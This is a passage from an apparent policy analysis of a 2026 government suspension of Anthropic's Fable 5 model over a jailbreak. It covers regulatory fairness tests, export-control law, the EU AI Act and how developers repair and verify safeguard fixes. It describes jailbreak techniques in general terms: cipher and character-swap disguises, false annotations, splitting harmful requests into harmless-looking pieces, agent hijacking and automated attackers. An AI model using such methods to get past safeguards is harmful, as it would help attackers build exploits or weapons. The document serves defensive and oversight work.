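The experts also asked for enforcement with "appropriate time given to remediate" and for the government to intervene only as far as safety requires. Both are sensible, but a developer needs more than time to find a weakness, judge how bad it is, repair it and know when the repair is finished. A request that leaves out what the developer needs for any of these steps will probably fail, even if the developer wants to comply. The first six tests below follow from these needs, and the seventh from the government's duty to treat companies fairly.

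1. The request names the weakness. "Fable 5 can be jailbroken" is true of every model. "This technique gets Fable 5 to write exploits" is something engineers can work on.
2. The agency shares enough evidence to reproduce it, including the prompts, the answers and the version of the model. If the evidence is classified, cleared staff can read it. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance before the two fell out, so the company probably had such staff.
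3. The request fits the severity. A bypass that gives attackers nothing new may justify a retest or a fix, but not a shutdown.
4. The developer can meet it with methods that exist.
5. The deadline suits the task. Anthropic took nearly five hours to switch the models off after Lutnick's letter arrived, and less than three weeks to train and release a new classifier. Ninety minutes may have been too short even for a shutdown.
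6. The agency says what would end the measure and who decides. For a fix, this means a residual rate and an agreed set of attempts to measure it on.
7. The agency treats comparable models alike, or explains why they are not comparable.

Members of Congress from both parties asked the Commerce Department about most of these points on 18 June. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether the department had given the developer the factual basis for its concern and a chance to fix the problem, whether other models had the same capability, and who in the administration could restore access. The last question matters because a developer that satisfies one office may find that another has the final decision. Anthropic was talking to the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the White House that month.

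### When waiting is the greater mistake

Officials who fear an attack within days may not have time for all of this. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* presents an export attorney's case for stopping access first and settling the technical merits later. A developer can switch a model back on in hours, but nobody can take back an exploit that an attacker already has.

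The danger was real. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 companies and government bodies. The company estimated that the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and the attackers had used prompts to get past the safeguards. The Foreign Policy In Focus article uses this case to argue that export controls cannot stop such attacks, but the case also shows that foreign spies will use a jailbreak if they have one.

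Officials also had a better reason than Amazon's report to worry about Fable 5 in particular. On launch day Xander Davies, who leads the red team at UK AISI, wrote that the institute had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak. Its testers got malicious answers to single questions within hours. After two more days of work, the jailbreak sometimes also worked for several steps of an attack by an AI agent, according to Wheatley (2026), in *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*. This falls short of a universal jailbreak, and nothing public shows that US officials relied on it. But the finding suggests a broader weakness than Amazon's report did, and it came from government testers with no commercial interest.

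A rough calculation shows how far the argument goes. Let p be the chance that the weakness is serious, H the expected harm per day if it is serious and the model stays up, and C the daily cost of a shutdown. A shutdown is better than doing nothing if

p × H > C

Suppose H is $1 billion and C is $20 million. A shutdown is then worthwhile at any probability above 2%. At 10%, it prevents $100 million of expected harm a day at a cost of $20 million, a net gain of $80 million. Nobody knows the true figures, but officials could easily believe numbers like these.

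The calculation also has to include lighter measures. If limiting the model to vetted users would prevent 90% of the harm and cost $5 million a day, the net gain would be $85 million a day, more than from a shutdown. The answer can also change with new evidence. If a weekend of testing lowered the estimated probability to 1%, a shutdown would prevent $10 million of harm a day at a cost of $20 million, and should end. The argument from urgency therefore supports a short pause for quick testing much more strongly than an open-ended one.

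Acting on weak evidence every time is also dangerous. Someone can raise a concern about almost any new model that has a 2% chance of being right, and companies would learn that they can get a competitor's product taken off the market by calling the White House. Officials can guard against this by limiting any action based on a first report to a few days.

In an emergency, an agency can reasonably relax some of the tests. It can share the full evidence a day or two after the pause begins and judge severity by the worst plausible case. It should still name the weakness and say what would end the pause, because both take only a few minutes.

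### Two demands from June

Press accounts attributed two different demands to the administration. In one, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. According to David Sacks, they wanted Anthropic to fix one weakness or take the model down until it was fixed.

The first demand fails the fourth test. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, noted in an earlier briefing that NIST and others have found that nobody can fully secure any AI system. Urgency does not make full security possible. If the agency wants a withdrawal, it should ask for one and show the evidence for it.

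"Pause until this one is fixed" is a much better request. It specifies a weakness and a condition for ending the pause, and Anthropic's new classifier showed that a developer could meet that condition. For the request to have been reasonable on 12 June, officials would also have had to share Amazon's evidence and define "fixed". Without a definition, a developer that took "fixed" to mean 99% and an agency that took it to mean 100% would not agree on when the pause should end.

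The two sides disagree about how severe the bypass was. Anthropic maintains that it gave attackers nothing new, in which case a fix without a pause would have been enough. A pause of a few days was defensible if officials sincerely and reasonably feared that the bypass worked on harder code and needed to find out whether it did. Eighteen days of controls is hard to defend on the public evidence, because a comparison with other models takes much less time.

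### The GAO study and equal treatment

People had got past the safeguards of other companies' models as well. In spring 2026, GAO investigators tested the four most used AI products, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. All four produced feasible attack plans, two for bombings meant to cause mass casualties and two for attacks on the electrical grid. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released publicly on 18 November, reports that safeguards did react by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts. The investigators got past them with common techniques, and each plan took less than 12 hours. They then used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that the plans were viable.

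GAO assigned each product at random to one scenario and did not say in its summary which product produced which plan, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). Even with the names, readers could not use the results to rank the products, because a product that helped plan a bombing might have refused to help attack the grid if asked.

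The study is strong evidence for the narrow claim that all four products would qualify for withdrawal if the standard were that somebody had got past a model's safeguards and obtained something dangerous. Company officials generally said they would keep improving safety, and no agency is publicly known to have ordered any of the four off the market.

GAO's findings do not show that the government should have treated Fable 5 like the other products, because GAO tested planning for physical attacks and the June order was about hacking. GAO also noted that the information was not new, although the products assembled it in hours rather than weeks or months. An official could argue that a jailbreak of a Mythos-level model gives an attacker far more than quicker access to existing information.

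The closest comparison is GPT-5.5, which the government left alone in June. UK AISI had tested it on a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the first Mythos model did so more often, according to the Foreign Policy In Focus article. A real difference in ability could justify different treatment, but the government would need to show that it had given both models the same test and applied the same threshold, and in June it published neither.

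### Agreements and purchasing power

Under a voluntary agreement, an agency can ask for anything in the table but cannot compel any of it. The developer may comply anyway to protect its reputation or to stay on good terms with a large customer.

The government has some power as a large customer, but a federal court recently set limits on that power. The Pentagon had told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its models by 5 pm on 27 February 2026. If the company refused, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without restrictions. Anthropic kept its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government then banned federal agencies from using its products and defence contractors from doing any business with it.

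On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had treated Anthropic unlawfully. According to her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes, but it had punished Anthropic for its speech, given the company no hearing beforehand and shown no urgency that would excuse the lack of one. The government's whole rationale was contained in a four-page memorandum, and its lawyers conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Fortune (2026) expected the government to fight the ruling.

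An agency can stop buying a model it considers unsafe, but it cannot use a safety concern as a pretext to ruin the developer. The February dispute was over contract terms rather than a jailbreak, but the lack of a hearing would be just as much of a problem if an agency blacklisted a company for refusing to fix a jailbreak.

### The export-control letter

Export law gave the government a much stronger power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send a company an "is informed" letter, which requires it to get a licence for certain exports from then on. BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chip equipment, usually about particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the June order unprecedented, because it applied to every foreign national in the world.

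In his letter, Lutnick gave as a legal ground the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story. He gave no facts to support this. The rule he cited, as BIS published it in 2024, allows a licence requirement for "specific exports" if there is an unacceptable risk of use by, or diversion to, military intelligence in listed countries. The risk of diversion could justify controls on sales to a third country, since a customer in Malaysia might pass access on to someone in China, but it is a strained basis for controlling sales to everyone.

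Lutnick also cited a law on emerging technologies, which lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls by informing a company. In FindLaw's text of the law, those controls apply to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", which describes an interagency process with a public comment period. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, may be right that the rule on military intelligence required no interagency review. His position is harder to reconcile with the law on emerging technologies, unless someone had already identified Fable 5's technology through that process.

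The order covered foreigners inside the US because releasing controlled technology to them counts as an export. It is doubtful that letting someone use a chatbot counts as a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user receives only an answer, not the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) or its source code. BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside export controls.

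The department can best reply by pointing to distillation, in which someone asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains a copy on the answers. But the same rules exclude compiled software from controls on releases inside the US, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct source code from it. Rozenshtein finds the legal framework "facially plausible" but notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access. The bill would have been unnecessary if the law already clearly covered remote access.

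The department had to give Anthropic very little explanation. Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally requires agencies to consult the public and justify their decisions in court. If Anthropic had applied for a licence, the department would have started from a presumption of denial.

A company can appeal within 45 days, which for Anthropic meant by 27 July. Under BIS's *Appeals and Judicial Review*, the appeal goes to the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who must answer in writing with reasons. The order normally stays in force during the appeal, and the Under Secretary's decision is final. The Under Secretary, Kessler, publicly defended the order in July, and the letter came from his boss, so the review is hardly independent.

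Courts have only a small role. A similar exemption in an earlier export law made licensing decisions "final and unreviewable", according to ACUS, a federal body that studies how agencies work. A company could still argue that an order violates the Constitution or goes beyond the statute. Judge Lin's ruling suggests that the constitutional argument is serious, although the government could claim urgency more convincingly over a jailbreak than over a contract.

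One customer, Legion LegalTech, asked a federal judge on 23 June to vacate the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. The department lifted the last controls a week later, which probably left the judge little to decide.

### What the European Commission can do

The EU's AI Act sets out a slower, more orderly route. Articles 91 to 93 give the European Commission powers over general-purpose AI models. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has had these powers only since 2 August 2026, so it could not have used them against Fable 5 in June.

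Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information from a developer. It must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants and set a deadline. Under Article 92, the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, can evaluate a model itself if the documents are not enough or if it is investigating a systemic risk, which is roughly a danger large enough to affect the whole EU market. It can demand access to the model and its source code, and can appoint independent experts to help.

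Under Article 93, the Commission can request measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it. It can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses either request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

At each stage the AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers commitments that would deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Anthropic's four commitments of 30 June would fit this procedure well, though under it they would be enforceable.

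On paper, the Act meets most of the seven tests. The developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission takes a measure, unless the matter is urgent, and can challenge a decision in the EU's courts. But the dialogue is optional. The Act also requires a prior evaluation for measures that reduce a risk but not for a recall, which the Commission need only find "necessary and appropriate". It would be odd for the most severe measure to need the least evidence, and a court would probably insist on proportionality.

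The main weakness is that the process could be slow. The Act has no separate emergency procedure with its own deadlines for these models, so a developer and the Commission could spend weeks on documents while attackers used a jailbreak.

### The example of vehicle recalls

American car safety law has dealt with a similar problem since 1966. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) must get dangerous products fixed without banning every car that could crash, so the law targets defects that pose an "unreasonable" risk to safety.

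A case usually begins with drivers' complaints. NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation and asks the manufacturer for information. If the concern remains, engineers do a longer analysis, which may include tests and comparisons with similar vehicles. The agency can then ask for a recall. If the manufacturer refuses, NHTSA issues an initial decision with the information supporting it and holds a public meeting where the company can reply. The agency can order a recall only after that meeting, and the company can fight the order in federal court. Nearly all manufacturers agree to a recall long before then. Separately, manufacturers must tell the agency within five working days of determining that a vehicle has a safety defect.

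Tesla's recall of Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, is a useful comparison because the remedy was software. NHTSA began investigating crashes in August 2021, and Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023. The cars stayed on the road throughout, and owners received the fix as a download. In April 2024 the agency opened a new inquiry into whether the fix had worked.

An AI agency could copy most of this process. The developer learns what the agency thinks is wrong, sees the evidence and gets a hearing before an order, and someone checks the repair. The agency would have to move faster, because more than two years is far too long for a jailbreak that attackers could copy in an afternoon. It would also have to publish less. NHTSA can publish almost everything because a description of a bad brake rarely helps anyone cause a crash, but a description of a jailbreak gives an attacker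 most of what they need.

### Did export controls create a licensing system?

Critics argue that the June order amounted to licensing AI models without Congress's agreement. The charge is literally true of two models, because Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before giving any foreigner access to them. For those models, the letter had much the same effect as the mandatory licence that the June 2 order had ruled out for its own voluntary review. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes developers and their customers as worried about further interventions.

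The defence is that Congress did legislate when it gave the department broad powers over exports in 2018. The department can send letters that take effect at once, because a public rule would warn the buyers the government wants to stop. It used this power on one company for 18 days and did not require anyone else to apply for a licence. That is an emergency measure rather than a licensing system, which would have standards, an application process and licences that a company could expect to get.

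The defence is right about the form, but OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-5.6 suggests that other developers had seen what could happen. Lutnick's letter of 26 June also recorded Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios. A company that expects an order if it launches without approval will ask for approval, even if the law doesn't require it. This causes delay, the main drawback of licensing, without providing the published standards and appeals that make licensing tolerable.

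An earlier attempt to control software shows why the missing procedure matters. In 2013, countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement, added controls on intrusion software, but the wording was so broad that it also covered the tools of legitimate security testers. When the Commerce Department proposed a rule to apply the controls, researchers and companies objected, and the department withdrew it. Public comment exposed the mistake before the rule applied to American defenders, whereas in June 2026 they learned of the order when Fable 5 stopped working.

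Some of the order's critics want the government to have the power to stop releases. According to Rozenshtein, Dario Amodei had written that month that "the government should have the power to block or deter deployment" of models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky. Amodei also wanted protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The disagreement is therefore mostly over who sets the standard and who checks the decision.

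Congress could combine the stages of a vehicle recall with a short emergency power. For example, an agency could suspend a model immediately after a credible report, but the suspension would expire after 14 days unless the agency showed its evidence to a judge, in secret if necessary. Under such a law, the order of 12 June would have expired on 26 June unless the department had persuaded a court that Fable 5 gave attackers something they could not get elsewhere.

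## How a developer fixes a weakness and shows that the fix works

Only the developer can repair the model, whatever an agency demands. The developer first acknowledges the report, reproduces the weakness and limits the harm while it looks for the cause. It then chooses a fix, tests it on variants of the original technique and lets outsiders try to break it. Finally, it publishes which attacks still work and keeps watching for new ones. Developers often do the later steps in private or not at all, so the public may learn that a fix exists but not how well it works.

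### The first hours

Acknowledging a report takes minutes, but not every developer does it. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the company sent only an automated reply. A researcher who hears nothing can't tell whether anyone is working on the problem, and may publish the technique to force a fix. A developer's lawyers may prefer silence, because a record of the report could help someone sue for negligence.

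Engineers then reproduce the weakness and measure how often the technique that exploits it succeeds, so that they can later tell how much a fix helped. A 1% success rate after a fix is an improvement only if the rate was higher before, and a great one if it was 90%. Engineers should also search the logs for anyone else who has used the technique.

Next, the developer finds out which layer failed. According to SC Media's report at launch, Fable 5's classifier works in two stages. A probe screens the model's internal activity for signs of misuse, and a second classifier makes the final decision on whatever the probe flags. If the probe misses a request, that request never reaches the second classifier, so retraining the second classifier wouldn't fix the miss.

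Meanwhile, the developer can contain the problem with cruder measures, such as suspending accounts or switching off a feature. Anthropic has promised to begin preliminary measures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, such as one that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks. It has not said how soon it would start containing less severe jailbreaks.

In 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and uses a computer on a person's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two security flaws that CAISI found and at first thought were useless to attackers because of other protections. The testers then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, and the combination worked about half the time. A sophisticated attacker could have used it to control the computer systems the agent could access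 in that session and to impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

The repair was probably so quick because part of the attack relied on ordinary software flaws. An attack that needs several steps fails if the developer blocks any one of them, and correcting a software flaw is usually much faster than training a model to ignore hostile text. OpenAI does not say which step it blocked, give a success rate after the repair or mention a retest by CAISI. If it corrected only the software flaws, the hijacking technique could become useful again when someone finds another flaw to combine it with.

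### Choosing a fix

| Fix | Speed | Strength | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained classifier | Days to weeks | Can block a whole family of related prompts, but may miss prompts unlike its training examples | Usually blocks more harmless requests |
| Retrained model | Usually weeks or longer, because the developer has to test the whole model again | Still helps when the classifier misses a request | Can change the model's behaviour on unrelated tasks |
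| Rerouting to a weaker model | Hours, if a classifier already recognises the subject | Limits the answer to what the weaker model can do | Worse answers for everyone who asks about that subject |
| Account and access limits | Minutes for one account, weeks to vet a large group of users | Stops people the developer has identified, but not those who can open new accounts | Locks out legitimate users who cannot prove who they are |

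The speeds are rough estimates. Developers often start with a crude fix and replace it when a more precise one is ready. For example, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because it thought the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon. Waiting for a precise classifier would have delayed the launch by weeks or months.

The precise version took several weeks of work, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, describing harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. It then produced new training examples from the rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the retrained classifier passed about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Questions about virology, toxicology and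 molecular design still go to the weaker model, which is now Claude Opus 5.

Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content, but did not publish how often it misses such content. When it announced the June cybersecurity fix, Anthropic gave the share of attacks that the new classifier blocks and admitted that the classifier also blocks more harmless requests, but did not say how many more. In both cases, it published a number for what had improved and only described what might have gotten worse. Readers need both numbers because a developer can improve either one while worsening the other by moving the line between allowed and blocked requests.

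### Repairing a prompt or rebuilding the safeguard

A developer also has to decide how much to change. Blocking one prompt is quick, but if the prompt worked because of a more general weakness, testers will soon find another that works. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes both narrow and broad fixes. Government testers attacked several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a system for detecting jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They ran some of these tests before release and others after.

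The testers found that false annotations in a request could get it past an early classifier, and Anthropic patched this weakness. Harmful requests disguised with ciphers and swapped characters also got through, so Anthropic made the classifiers better at recognising disguised text, whatever the encoding. Another technique broke harmful text into pieces that looked harmless, which led to changes in the filters.

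After one universal jailbreak was found, Anthropic decided that patching it alone was not enough and restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness. Restructuring is slower than patching, and the new design needs testing from the beginning, but otherwise the company would have had to patch each new jailbreak of that class as somebody found it. The testers also built an automated system that turned a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic was still using that result to improve its safeguards when it published the post in September 2025.

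Testers at UK AISI had a similar arrangement with OpenAI from May 2025, for safeguards against biological misuse. They attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and they attacked it again, with meetings about once a week. The testers sent more than a dozen detailed reports. Some reports led OpenAI to change the product's engineering, others to change how it enforced its policies or to train its classifiers further. In several cases, the testers had found product configurations that let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation, a problem that better classifiers could not have fixed.

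Both companies gave the testers much more than an ordinary attacker has. Anthropic supplied unprotected versions of its models, documents on how the safeguards worked, and the classifiers' live scores. OpenAI gave UK AISI access to the written reasoning of its safety monitors and switched off account bans. The testers could therefore find weaknesses that might have taken an outsider months to discover. Their tests are a good way to find things to repair, but their success rates are a poor guide to how often a real attack would work.

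The governments have confirmed this work. NIST wrote that the companies had described "concrete security improvements" resulting from CAISI's research, and the UK AI Security Institute welcomed the two posts. Both agencies referred readers to the companies for details. Neither post reports how often attacks still succeeded after any of the repairs, so the public knows that the companies fixed the weaknesses but not how completely.

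### The new classifier for Fable 5

The best-known fix is a classifier that Anthropic trained after the order of 12 June 2026. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still provide information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

Requests that the new classifier blocks still go to Opus 4.8, an older model that could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration exploit in Anthropic's own tests. The user might therefore get much the same answer, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stop it. If Anthropic is right that the bypass gave attackers nothing new, the fix removed very little danger. The fix would matter far more if officials were right to fear that the technique also worked on harder code, because Opus 4.8 is much weaker on such code.

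Anthropic did not publish how many attempts its 99% figure is based on, or how much those attempts differed from Amazon's wording. CAISI's researchers could have made up for these missing details, but their praise, which Anthropic relayed, covered both the old and new safeguards, so it doesn't show that the fix improved anything.

CAISI does not appear to have published a statement of its own. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) calls the safeguards "US-approved", but its account of CAISI's tests comes from Anthropic, so it is not an independent source for the tests.

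Lutnick came closest to an official account. He withdrew the controls based on an "evaluation of the diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Bove (2026) reports that Lutnick also wrote of two weeks' work to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. He doesn't mention a retest or a success rate in either quotation. The department was satisfied enough to lift the controls, but the reason could have been the classifier, Anthropic's promises to cooperate, or both.

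### Testing on variants

To test a fix properly, the developer has to withhold some variants of the jailbreak from the engineers working on the fix. Suppose testers write 1,000 variants and the engineers train a classifier on 500 of them. If the classifier then blocks all 500, it may only have learned to recognise those examples. If it also blocks 495 of the other 500, it has probably learned something more general. The withheld variants should include other languages, harder tasks and requests that develop gradually over a long conversation.

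The strength of the evidence also depends on the number of attempts. If a safeguard lets through 1% of attempts, there is still a 37% chance that 100 independent attempts will all fail. Blocking all 100 is therefore weak evidence that the true success rate is below 1%. Supporting that claim with 95% confidence takes about 300 independent attempts without a single success, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

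A model can withstand even a long list of prompts more easily than a person who learns from each failure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, which succeeded Fable 5 in September, describes a test that is more like a real attack. An AI model without safeguards plays the attacker and can make up to 400 calls to the model under test. It can see which requests the safeguards block, return to an earlier point in the conversation, and try a different approach. An automated check then confirms whether the attack achieved its goal, such as encrypting a victim's files. This kind of test is useful for checking a fix because the attacker can try workarounds the engineers never considered. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

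### What a 99% block rate means over 100 tries

A person who fails once can try again. If a safeguard blocked each try independently 99% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or about 63%. At 99.9% it would be about 10%. "Over 99%" could mean either figure, so the developer should publish a more exact one.

An attacker's attempts to get past a classifier are not independent, because the result can depend on the wording and because attackers learn from their failures. Suppose a request can be worded in 100 ways, and the classifier always blocks 99 of them and never blocks the other, so its block rate across the wordings is 99%. A person who picks one wording at random and repeats it 100 times has only a 1% chance of success, because a wording that fails once will always fail. A person who tries all 100 wordings is certain to succeed, and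 can then reuse the one that works or post it online.

Monitoring reduces the number of tries an attacker gets. If the developer bans an account after five blocked requests, the attacker's chance under the simple formula falls from 63% to about 5%, but using 20 accounts raises it back to 63%. Bans therefore help most when new accounts are hard to get, or when the developer can tell that one person controls all 20. Bans also need human judgement, since a security professional may trigger five blocks in a morning of legitimate work.

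The British tests of OpenAI's safeguards suggest that monitoring can work well. By the end of the testing, finding a universal jailbreak that evaded the whole system took sophisticated techniques and set off a large number of moderation flags. OpenAI concluded that it would probably catch and ban a malicious person who tried the same thing. But monitoring protects mainly against people who develop a jailbreak on the developer's own service, because someone who gets a finished one from a friend may need only a single try.

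### What a small rise in false positives costs

As a hypothetical example, suppose users send a model a million harmless requests a day. If a new classifier wrongly blocks 1.5% of them and the old one blocked 1.0%, the number of wrongly blocked requests rises from 10,000 to 15,000 a day.

These interruptions mostly affect a few kinds of user. If all the blocks fall on the 50,000 requests that involve security or difficult programming, the classifier goes from blocking 20% of those requests to blocking 30%. An AI agent that makes many requests to finish a single job is also more likely to be interrupted. At the average rates, and if the blocks were independent, the chance of at least one block in a job of 50 requests rises from 39% to 53%.

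The actual false-positive rates are not public. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that, at launch, Anthropic said Fable 5 handed over to the older model in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure is not a false-positive rate, because it includes correct blocks and covers biology and chemistry as well as cybersecurity. Anthropic gave no new figure when it introduced the June classifier. The handover reduces the harm of a false positive, because the user still gets an answer from a fairly capable model. But for a programmer in the middle of a long task, a sudden switch to a weaker model can do more harm than a refusal, especially if they overlook the notice.

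### Later results

By September, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable 5, though still more than Opus 5. Part of the improvement came from a policy change that now lets everyone use Fable 5.1 to find vulnerabilities in source code, but not in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to examine.

In June, Amazon's researchers had needed a jailbreak to get similar behaviour. Less than three months later, most of the behaviour that led the government to restrict Fable 5 was an ordinary feature of a more capable model. Anthropic had a good technical reason to change its policy, though the change could also be taken as evidence that the June fix was mainly for the government's benefit. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 made some progress towards finding a flaw in 80.0% of trials and the widely available Opus 5 in 79.4%, so blocking this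 work in the Fable models no longer kept much from attackers. But Opus 5 was much weaker at writing exploits, earning the top score on only four targets in the same test, compared with 17 for Mythos 5.1. Fable 5.1's safeguards still aim to block exploit writing.

Three outside organisations tested the safeguards on the new model, Fable 5.1. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests, but never got a complete working exploit from the model alone and found no universal jailbreak. 10a Labs ran over 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker tried to extract information for 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones, and succeeded on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones.

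Trajectory Labs also reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and concluded that the policy allowed one. In the other ten, the testers had divided the work into pieces that each looked defensive or educational. Six of these produced no working exploit, and the remaining four needed a weaker model to supply the critical steps.

Anthropic expects that weaker models would do about as well on their own. That is plausible, but running them alone on the same tasks and publishing the results would have been better. If the weaker models failed, Fable 5.1 had made a real contribution. A classifier that judges one conversation at a time would have difficulty preventing this kind of help, because the harmful purpose appears only when somebody puts the pieces together. The developer has a better chance if it reviews an account's activity over several days.

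These are the most informative published tests, because Anthropic gives the hours and the number of requests and describes the partial failures. However, Anthropic hired the testers and wrote the summary, and the tests covered a new model, not the June classifier. They show that the later safeguards are hard to break, but not how well the original fix worked.

### Deadlines

In software security, people who find flaws have long influenced how quickly companies fix them. The finder agrees to keep the flaw secret for a limited period, usually a few months, and may then publish it, so a company that does nothing can expect its customers to hear about it eventually. CERT/CC, a coordination centre that has handled such reports since 1988, has traditionally allowed 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days, or seven if attackers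 are already using the flaw.

AI developers have offered very little that compares with this. In its June and July announcements, Anthropic promised a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock, but it set no deadline for repairing a jailbreak. Someone should therefore read an urgent report even on a Saturday night, but the repair could still take weeks.

The periods allowed for fixing software flaws would be too long for many jailbreaks, because they include time for thousands of customers to install a patch. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can update the classifier for everyone at once. A jailbreak is also easier to use than most software flaws, since an attacker may only have to paste in some text. OpenAI repaired the flaws in ChatGPT Agent in one business day, and Anthropic retrained its cybersecurity classifier in under three weeks. On that evidence,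 developers could promise a reply within a day, containment of serious weaknesses within three days and a tested repair within 30. Weaknesses that require a new design would take longer, but the developer could explain why.

Publishing a jailbreak after the deadline is more dangerous than publishing a software vulnerability, because the same jailbreak may work on another company's model, or on one that people have downloaded and nobody can repair. It would be safer to publish that the weakness existed, how severe it was and when it was fixed, but withhold the prompts.

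### Bounties

Some developers pay people to look for weaknesses. Under its standing programme, Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about biological threats. It gives accepted participants free access to a test version of its latest safeguards and a set of harmful questions that they try to make the model answer. Participants can submit a report at any time. They must sign a non-disclosure agreement, which covers even jailbreaks that Anthropic has already fixed.

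The cybersecurity programme that Anthropic started after the June dispute has almost the opposite terms. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing an agreement. Researchers may publish their findings after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same technique to other affected companies.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to the pressure on Anthropic after the government restricted Fable 5. Another reason could be that a leaked biological jailbreak would do more harm. That risk would justify keeping the prompts and answers secret, but not a lasting ban on revealing that a weakness existed and how long it took to fix. A researcher who has agreed to such a ban cannot warn the public that a fix has failed.

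Bounties are also a good way to test a repair. Anthropic has paid researchers to attack classifiers that it had not yet deployed publicly. A developer could do the same with a repaired classifier and offer the largest reward to the person who reported the original weakness, who probably knows best where the repair might fail. Bounties are less useful for showing that the repair works, because a lack of submissions may only mean that the best jailbreakers were busy or disliked the terms.

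A group of American universities released FLARE-AI in July 2026 for researchers who would rather not deal with a developer directly. The tool sends reports of AI weaknesses to CERT/CC, which can coordinate a response among several companies. It is at an early stage, and developers don't have to take part.

### Signs of a poor fix

A poor fix often blocks only the exact wording in the report. An outsider can test for this by translating the prompt, changing the example or asking for the same help in two steps. If the jailbreak works again, the weakness is still there. Making the model refuse the whole subject can also hide a poor fix, because it blocks every variant of the prompt, including harmless ones. This is acceptable as containment for a few days, but the developer should not present it as a repair.

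It is also a bad sign if nobody outside the company has retested the fix. The engineers who built it tend to test for the attacks they had in mind, and their employer wants a favorable result. Outsiders who can publish the result, or at least confirm it, should do the retest.

An announcement without a residual rate is little more than a promise. "We have patched this" could mean that one attempt in ten still works or one in ten thousand. Even a rate means little without the number of attempts and the rate before the fix. A developer can provide all of this in a few lines without helping attackers, as in this invented notice:

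> On 3 March we retrained the classifier that failed. Of 1,000 test prompts, none of which was in the training data, 870 succeeded before the change and six succeeded afterwards. An outside laboratory wrote half of the prompts and has confirmed the results. Wrongly blocked requests rose from 1.0% to 1.2%. We will repeat the test in 30 days and after every change to the model.

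## How to judge whether a developer took a warning seriously

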